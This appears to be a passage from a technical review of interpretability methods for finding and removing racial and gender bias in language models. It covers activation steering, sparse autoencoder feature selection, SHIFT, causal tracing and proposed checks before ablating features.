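Tripathy and Buckmann could change a model's mortgage decisions with racial information but could not find a feature for it. They tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27 percent of applications with White-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions.

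To see whether the model still held information about race that could affect a decision, they computed the average difference between the paired activations at each layer:

μ = mean(h_Black − h_White)

They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations of individual applications:

h′ = h + d × α × μ

Here d is +1 to push toward the Black average and −1 to push toward the White average, and α sets the strength, up to 40. The four test groups were approved and denied applications with White or Black names, each pushed toward the other race's average.

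The steering sample contained 32 approved applications with White names. At the highest strength, steering these toward the Black average in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of them into denials. The other three combinations had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering was instead most effective on applications with Black names. Llama-3.1-8B gave incoherent output at the layers where steering had an effect.

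These edits were very strong. The average difference was only about 1 percent as large as the activation, so multiplying it by 40 adds a change about 40 percent as large. The experiment shows that moving the activation in this direction can change a decision, but the original decisions were almost identical for the two races.

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, and far fewer decisions changed. But the average difference between those pairs was also much smaller, so unless they rescaled it, the same α produced a smaller intervention. A control vector of equal length would show whether the direction matters as well as the size.

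Tripathy and Buckmann searched for features by applying the regression described earlier, with the credit variables held fixed, to autoencoders with about 16,000 features at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. None of the features with the largest race coefficients had a recognizable connection with race. They suggest that the model may spread racial information over many features, or that the autoencoders may be too small to have a separate feature for it.

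A third possibility is that the autoencoder loses the information. A difference of about 1 percent could easily fall within the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers could check this by recomputing the average racial difference from the reconstructed activations. If most of the difference had disappeared, no method of ranking the autoencoder's features would find it.

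The search also looked only at the last token, so it could have missed features that are active only at the name.

The steering vector is a difference in means between two groups, one of the simplest correlational measures. It is a usable direction in the full activations, so correlation does not fail in general. But the same comparison revealed nothing recognizable in the autoencoder's features.

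### Detecting a stereotype and producing one

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, tested a different activation score on GPT-2 Small. The sentences come from StereoSet and have three versions, which end in a stereotyped word, its opposite or an unrelated word. Each unit in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and in the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), gets the score

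score = ½ × (a_stereotype / a_opposite) + ½ × (a_stereotype / a_unrelated)

where a is the unit's activation on each version. The highest score was above 700,000. D'Souza set the 100 highest-scoring units of each type to zero, one at a time. On average, this lowered the likelihood of the stereotyped word by only 0.01 to 0.03 percent, and the largest reduction was 0.71 percent. Between 41 and 51 percent of the removals made the stereotype *more* likely.

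The score may be part of the problem, because a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. A unit with activations of 2, 1 and 1 on the three versions scores 2. A unit with activations of 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.01 scores about 500, even though it is almost inactive and responds equally to the stereotyped and unrelated words. The top of the list may therefore be mostly units that happened to be near zero on one version.

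In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, D'Souza trained a probe on the outputs of the attention heads to tell which of two sentences was stereotyped. The probe was right about 73 percent of the time in GPT-2 and 80 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza used Shapley values, which average a unit's contribution over many combinations of other units, to find the units the probe relied on most. Removing about 5 percent of the units reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

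Removing the highest-ranked units from the language model barely changed its StereoSet score, where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. The score moved from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama. Shapley values are a form of attribution, but here they explained the probe's output, not the language model's.

D'Souza attributes the weak effect to redundancy, since other units and the residual stream can still carry the same information. The probe may also have learned something simpler, that words like "dirty" tend to appear in the stereotyped versions and "clean" in the others. A probe trained only on GPT-2's token embeddings got 73.4 percent right, about the same as the one trained on attention outputs, so much of what the attention probe detected was present before the model had processed the sentence. Removing units that help recognize those words would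 not necessarily change which of them the model is more likely to write.

### Selecting features by the model's answers

Cho and colleagues correlate features with something closer to the output. Their method, CorrSteer, which they presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, looks for features that are more active while the model is generating a correct answer. It then amplifies them, adding each feature's direction multiplied by its average activation on correct answers. There are three versions:

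- CorrSteer-S uses the single feature with the highest correlation.
- CorrSteer-A uses the best feature from each layer.
- CorrSteer-P starts with the same features as CorrSteer-A, tests each one separately on validation questions, and keeps only those that raise accuracy.

They also measure damage with a side effect ratio:

SER = answers that became wrong / all changed answers

In practice, they count only changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. If steering changes 100 answers in these ways and 20 of them become wrong, the ratio is 0.2. The next table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B on BBQ. Cho and colleagues selected features separately for the ambiguous and disambiguated questions. The last row shows the results for features selected by mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear relationships.

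| Method | Ambiguous accuracy | SER | Disambiguated accuracy | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5% | | 75.4% | |
| CorrSteer-S | 62.4% | 0.00 | 75.7% | 0.16 |
| CorrSteer-A | 62.1% | 0.09 | 76.5% | 0.27 |
| CorrSteer-P | 66.0% | 0.00 | 76.5% | 0.16 |
| Mutual information | 64.8% | 0.00 | 76.3% | 0.17 |

On ambiguous questions, amplifying one feature from every layer did no better than amplifying a single feature. Pruning clearly improved the results and kept features in only 7 of 25 layers. So most of the features that correlated best with correct answers in their layer did not help when amplified alone, or helped too little to be kept. But on MMLU, a general knowledge test, the pruned version (CorrSteer-P) scored slightly lower than the unpruned one (CorrSteer-A). CorrSteer-P's lead over mutual information on BBQ is also smaller than the variation between random seeds.

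In Llama-3.1-8B, the single feature left ambiguous accuracy unchanged at 84.0 percent. CorrSteer-A raised it to 86.8 percent and CorrSteer-P to 87.1 percent.

The side effect ratio measures accuracy more than bias. The right answer to every ambiguous question is "unknown", so any edit that makes the model answer "unknown" more often will have a ratio near zero. The ratio also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, such as from blaming the grandfather to blaming the grandson, even though they change the model's bias. Cho and colleagues report accuracy on BBQ but not the bias score, which would show such changes.

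### Is the improvement about bias?

The features that Cho and colleagues selected for ambiguous BBQ questions do not look like bias features. None of the 25 in Gemma 2 2B has a description that mentions a demographic group. Many concern code, punctuation or document structure, and the one with the highest correlation (0.554) responds to phrases about scientific research. Two of the features selected in Llama seem more relevant. One responds to themes of neutrality and balance, and the other to beliefs about social dynamics.

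Features selected on MMLU worked at least as well as those selected on BBQ. In one run, the MMLU features raised accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions from 59.1 to 64.0 percent, while features selected on those questions raised it to 62.1 percent. But the MMLU features lowered accuracy on disambiguated questions from 75.4 to 74.6 percent. A slightly greater tendency to answer "unknown" would produce this pattern, because "unknown" is correct for ambiguous questions and wrong for disambiguated ones. This explanation fits the BBQ features less well, because they raised accuracy on disambiguated questions to 76.1 percent.

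Another possibility is that the features help the model answer in the required format, which Cho and colleagues say happened on BBQ. They tested this by dropping 11 features related to formatting and code and steering with the other 14. Accuracy on ambiguous questions was 63.9 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for CorrSteer-A, so they conclude that formatting features are noise for bias tasks. But they describe the 14 as covering medicine, research, mathematics and chemistry, and chemistry appears only in the MMLU list. If the 14 came from that list, they should be compared with its full set, which scored 64.0 percent, and the formatting features would have made almost no difference.

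Two controls support the selection method, although Cho and colleagues ran them on MMLU, not BBQ. Accuracy fell from 52.2 percent without steering to 6.24 percent with shuffled labels and 6.29 percent with random features. Most of these failures were invalid answers. When the researchers forced the model to choose A, B, C or D, the scores were 28.63 and 28.66 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

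These controls rule out the idea that any steering would improve MMLU scores. But the collapse is surprising, since most autoencoder features are rarely active and adding their average activation should change little. A better control for BBQ would take similarly active random features and prune them in the same way. It would also show how much of the improvement comes from pruning, which might find helpful features even in a random list.

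### Useful features further down the list

Pruning removes unhelpful features from a list but cannot add ones that the ranking missed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* examines this problem for four statistical scores, including differences in mean activation and mutual information. The researchers kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with features chosen at random from ranks 50 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of these mixed sets steered better than the original top 100.

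They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several similar features. One of them may get a high score while another with a comparable effect gets a low one. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Take the highest-ranked features as a core.
2. For each core feature, add the features with the most similar decoder directions from a larger pool of high-ranked candidates.
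3. Reduce the strength of each added feature according to how much it differs from the core.

On Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, this raised steering success by between 0 and 4.5 percentage points. The largest improvement was in making Llama's output less toxic, where success rose from 80.8 to 85.3 percent with features chosen by difference in means. Simply taking ten times as many features made the results worse.

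The size of the benefit is uncertain. For what appears to be the same test on Gemma 2 2B, one table shows an improvement from 68.57 to 70.22 percent and another from 73.77 to 73.79 percent. Features with similar directions also do not always represent similar concepts. A feature for anger has a neighbor that responds to profanity, which is related, but a feature for differing perspectives in relationships has a neighbor that responds to programming errors. The tasks were toxicity, sentiment and conflicts between a prompt and the model's own knowledge, so the method is untested on demographic bias.

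In the hospital study, Ahsan and Wallace's sparse probe gave its largest weight to a feature for "African-American" in the 2B model. Their later search through feature descriptions found another feature for the same term, which was not among the probe's top five. Removing only the probe's top feature would have left this other one in place.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that selecting features by mutual information can require more than 50 features in a single layer. Many of them are redundant and have only minor effects, which weakens the steering overall.

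### When correlation is enough

Correlation is often enough for an audit that aims to discover what a model associates with a group. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones, and they give fairness audits as an example. The hospital feature is such a discovery, because nobody had to suspect a link with cocaine or incarceration before the search found it. The link is worth knowing about even if removing the feature doesn't fix the model's decisions.

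An audit that finds no bias-related features is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. Tripathy and Buckmann warn that feature-based audits could give a false sense of security, since their own audit found no race features in a model whose decisions they could reverse with racial information. Correlation alone is also not enough to explain a difference in a model's answers, so *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) links differences in output to features and then tests those links by intervention.

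Correlation can also screen features before a test that takes more compute. It can reduce a dictionary of 16,000 features to a few dozen, which is few enough to ablate or amplify one at a time. These edits are necessary because, as Guo and colleagues proved, activations and outputs observed on ordinary prompts do not in general determine what an edit will do. Two models could behave identically on every prompt in a dataset and still respond differently to an edit that pushes their activations in a direction the prompts never do.

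In one set of experiments, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions from a linear probe were right in only 17 to 35 percent, worse than a coin toss. This is probably because the probe read only the last token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere.

Correlation is more likely to find features that work for steering when the label describes the model's output, as in CorrSteer. Cho and colleagues also used correlation on stereotyped text with GPT-2 to select features for each type of bias, then steered with them. A classifier's fairness score rose from 0.177 to 0.616 for gender and from 0.308 to 0.769 for race. They did not report fluency for this test, so damaged text may account for some of the increase.

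Steering in the opposite direction did much less. The gender bias score rose from 0.897 to 0.922, and the bias score for LGBTQ+ people fell from 0.941 to 0.882. Cho and colleagues describe gender bias as rising from 0.177 to 0.922, but 0.177 is the fairness score from the other test.

Using labels taken from the model's output does not guarantee success. When Shan and Mueller removed the features that correlated with Gemma's own race labels for occupations, race bias got slightly worse. They had far fewer prompts than Cho and colleagues, and they did not first test whether removing each feature helped.

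## How can a located feature be checked before it is removed?

Attribution and correlation scores cannot show whether a feature is unwanted. Features for "she" and "hospital" could both make a model more likely to predict that a person is a nurse, but only the "she" feature should be removed. Someone has to make that judgment and then test what happens when the feature is removed.

### Inspecting features by hand

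Marks and colleagues built this judgment into a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It starts from a sparse feature circuit, which consists of a small set of autoencoder features that account for much of a behavior and estimates of how those features affect one another. In a circuit for verb agreement, for example, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some mark the boundaries of a clause between subject and verb, and some promote the matching verb form.

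They tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by learning gender alone. The method has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of a language model, here the small Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses.
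2. Use integrated gradients to find the features with the largest effect on the classifier's log-loss. This gave a circuit of 67 features from all parts of the model.
3. Inspect each feature, reading the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change most without it. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
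4. Set those features to zero.
5. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased biographies with the features still at zero.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows how often each classifier's answer matched the person's profession, how often it matched their gender (50 percent means no connection), and its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

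| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

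The first two columns imply that the unedited classifier correctly classified 99 percent of male professors and female nurses but only 25 percent of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to about 93 and 85 percent, and retraining raised them to 95 and 91. Concept bottleneck probing, an existing method in which the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches a list of concepts, did less well.

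SHIFT relies on human judgment instead of gender labels, and on average this worked as well as using the labels to choose the 55 features. Marks and colleagues also tried to inspect neurons but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used gender labels to choose 55 neurons, accuracy reached only 75.5 percent, though 55 may be too few. On verb agreement, they needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's performance, but fewer than 100 features to explain most of it.

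A better dictionary can help too. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with an autoencoder designed to capture rarer concepts. Before retraining, accuracy on the worst group rose from 76.0 to 88.5 percent, but overall accuracy rose only from 88.5 to 90.2 percent. After retraining, the two autoencoders performed almost equally well.

The top features in Shan and Mueller's experiment would be harder to inspect, because a description such as "programming syntax" does not show whether a feature carries a stereotype.

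### Can word detectors solve the task?

The biographies may be too easy a test, because words like "she" and "Mr." reveal a person's gender. Other researchers reran the experiment and removed only the 10 of the 55 features that belong to the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined information from different words. This gave an accuracy of 85.6 percent overall and 72.3 percent for the worst group, close to the result of removing all 55. Removing the other 45 gave 84 percent overall but 58.5 percent for the worst group.

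They also tried deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies before training a classifier. Without an autoencoder, this classifier reached 93.7 percent accuracy overall and 89.2 percent for the worst group using activations from an early layer, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5 percent. With a different language model, they got 92.7 percent from the embeddings alone.

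These results undermine the claim that the biographies show a practical need for autoencoders. They do not show that SHIFT is a bad method, and the critics do not say it is. SHIFT can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, whereas deleting words only works if researchers already know which words are the problem.

Deletion would not work for occupation stereotypes either. A prompt that asks for the gender of an "engineer" contains no gendered word about the engineer to delete, so the association has to come from the model. SHIFT might be more useful there, but its success at removing the influence of "she" is weak evidence for that.

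### Replacing the person with a probe

Inspecting features by hand takes time, and two people may disagree. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure as spurious correlation removal. They train one probe on the biased biographies to predict profession and another to predict gender. They then score each feature i by its contribution to the gender probe:

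I_i = (d_i · p) × (x̄₁ − x̄₀)

Here d_i is the feature's decoder direction, p is the gender probe's weight vector, and x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the feature's mean activations for the two genders. The features with the largest scores are set to zero, and the profession probe is tested on balanced biographies.

This is an attribution score, but it explains the probe's output rather than the language model's. The second factor is the difference in mean activation, one of the correlation scores described earlier. A feature can therefore rank high because it makes gender easy for the probe to detect, even if the language model never uses that feature.

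In another version, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the person. It reads examples of what activates each high-scoring feature and keeps features related to profession from being removed. Its agreement with human labels was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 1 is perfect). Results with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so the researchers consider the faster probe-only version a good substitute.

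The final score is the share of the lost accuracy that the edit recovers:

S = (A_edited − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

A_balanced is the accuracy of a probe trained on data without the misleading correlation. For the original SHIFT result before retraining, S would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

*SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for autoencoders, includes this measure and applies it to product reviews as well as biographies. *Aligned Training* (2026) used the measure to compare ways of training autoencoders, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) calculated it after removing between 2 and 100 features.

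The automated version can recover far less than SHIFT did. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the top 20 gender features from one layer of Pythia-70M, whereas SHIFT had removed 55 features from many parts of the same model. Their best method recovered 6.6 percent of the lost accuracy for professors and nurses and 1.3 percent for architects and journalists. They suggest that one of their weaker methods failed because its dictionary contained more than 20 similar gender features, so some stayed active.

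The measure may also be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tracked it while training four autoencoders. With 10 features removed, the score fell during training for two of the four, as if training had made them worse. In tests on artificial data with known features, worse autoencoders tended to score higher when many features were removed. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the measure to evaluate autoencoders.

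That criticism concerns comparisons between dictionaries. Testing an edit on biographies in which gender no longer predicts profession is still a sensible check.

### Does locating something show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic doubt about whether locating a fact in a model helps in editing it. The paper studies causal tracing, a method for locating facts. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activations at one place in the model and measures how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.5, restoring those activations has recovered 54 percent of the lost probability.

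Hase and colleagues used tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, then tried to overwrite each one by editing the weights at different layers. The tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there worked. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 percent.

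Tracing may have predicted editing success poorly partly because the editing method worked almost everywhere. Average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer, which is the goal closest to removing a bias. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation in success.

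They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to another layer can override it. They think tracing shows where a model carries information, but not necessarily where best to change it.

An attribution score estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero, so it is directly relevant if the plan is to do that on similar prompts. Hase and colleagues instead wrote new information into the weights. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using attribution to decide where to retrain a model or steer it hard than against using it to choose which features to set to zero.

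### Later evidence

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a successful edit can be misleading evidence of where a feature is located. They used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. With a simple steering method, editing these heads made the answers more truthful than editing random heads did. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked just as well. When they edited single heads chosen at random, five of the 24 could each match retraining the whole model, and none of the five stood out in the probe results.

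Training can adjust an edit in many ways to produce the desired answer, whichever heads the edit acts on. Zeroing a feature leaves nothing to adjust, so a comparison with random features is more informative for ablation. This comparison can still show only that the chosen features matter more than random ones, not that the bias is located only in them.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that restricting edits to certain parts of a model can help, depending on how those parts are chosen. They tested this by making three models give a different sport for certain athletes. Changing parts chosen by causal tracing or attribution often worked no better than changing the whole model. Results were better when they changed the layers where a probe's ability to read the athlete's sport rose sharply, before the model had turned that information into an answer.

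Edits made where the model represents the knowledge held up better than edits guided by attribution when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. They had expected attribution to favor components that extract and format an answer, which would leave the underlying knowledge in place for another prompt to retrieve. Attribution to a label like "Male" could have the same weakness.

How well the location of fact recall predicts the best layers to edit can also vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, gradient attribution and ablation gave consistent locations for fact recall within each model. The correlation between these locations and the best layers to edit was 0.98 in a model called LLaDA but only 0.33 in another, Dream, because edits to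 Dream also worked well across many other layers.

Agreement among methods is therefore not enough to confirm a located feature. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that testing one attribution method against another's results only measures whether the two agree. It avoids this problem by choosing which parameters will store certain information before the model learns it. Researchers have no such record of where an ordinary model stores stereotypes, so they have to judge a feature by what happens when they change it.

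### Side effects of steering

A feature's description may not reveal those effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes tests of 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias or political views. Staff picked the features by the kinds of text that activated them, then steered with each one at different strengths.

One feature that responded to discussions of gender bias was labeled "gender bias awareness", but raising its steering strength from −5 to 5 increased the BBQ gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. On political questions, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9 percent.

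Amplifying a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability score by 7 percent without lowering accuracy on BBQ. A neutrality feature also reduced bias in all nine categories, with a possible small loss of accuracy. Neither feature is specific to a demographic group, so a search for features that detect particular groups could have missed both.

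For all 29 features, strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. In a limited comparison, ordinary prompting had side effects of a similar size. The bias results are noisy because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from ten samples.

The geometry of a dictionary may give some warning of a feature's effects before anyone runs the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how crowded each feature is, meaning how closely its decoder direction resembles those of its 50 nearest neighbors. They then measured the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. More crowded features tended to need less strength, with a correlation of −0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, but the correlation was weaker in Llama and absent in a late layer of Gemma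 2 2B.

A likely reason is that steering one feature also pushes the model along similar directions. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one adds 2 units along the other. The neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbors of hard-to-steer features.

This could make a crowded feature easy to steer but risky, since its neighbors may have other effects as well. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects and studied only refusal, so this is still a guess. Related evidence comes from unlearning, or training a model to forget something. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and methods fixed. Models that represented different kinds of knowledge more separately lost less other knowledge when they forgot the target. Some models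 may therefore be harder to edit without side effects, however well researchers choose the features.

### Six checks before removing a feature

These results justify six checks, all on prompts that played no part in choosing the features.

1. **Ablate the shortlist exactly.** This replaces the scores with measured effects. Testing 50 features one at a time on 200 prompts takes about 10,000 extra runs. Researchers should also remove the full list together, in case some of the features are redundant.

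2. **Remove equally many random features.** These should be similarly active, and one random set is not enough. If the chosen features were no better than random, they would still beat all of ten random sets about 9 percent of the time. With 19 sets, the chance falls to 5 percent.

3. **Match the size of the intervention.** Removing a set of features changes the activation vector by the sum of each activation times its decoder direction, and the length of that sum is the size of the edit. For two features with activations of 3 and 4, it is 5 if their directions are perpendicular but 6.1 if their cosine similarity is 0.5. An edit that changes the activations twice as much as its control may have a larger effect for that reason alone.

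4. **Test recognition.** The edited model should still label names correctly and use a person's gender when the text states it. Results for each group matter too, as the biographies show. Researchers should also count answers that become wrong, as the side effect ratio does, because equal numbers of gains and losses leave the average unchanged.

5. **Try a second prompt format.** An edit may remove only the model's usual way of giving a biased answer, which is why Guo, Syed and colleagues switched to multiple choice. Bias scores can also depend heavily on the order of the prompt, as they did in Shan and Mueller's experiment.

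6. **Test general ability.** Anthropic used two question-answering tests, one on general knowledge and one on medical research. Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's writing, so researchers should also compare longer answers to ordinary requests before and after the edit.
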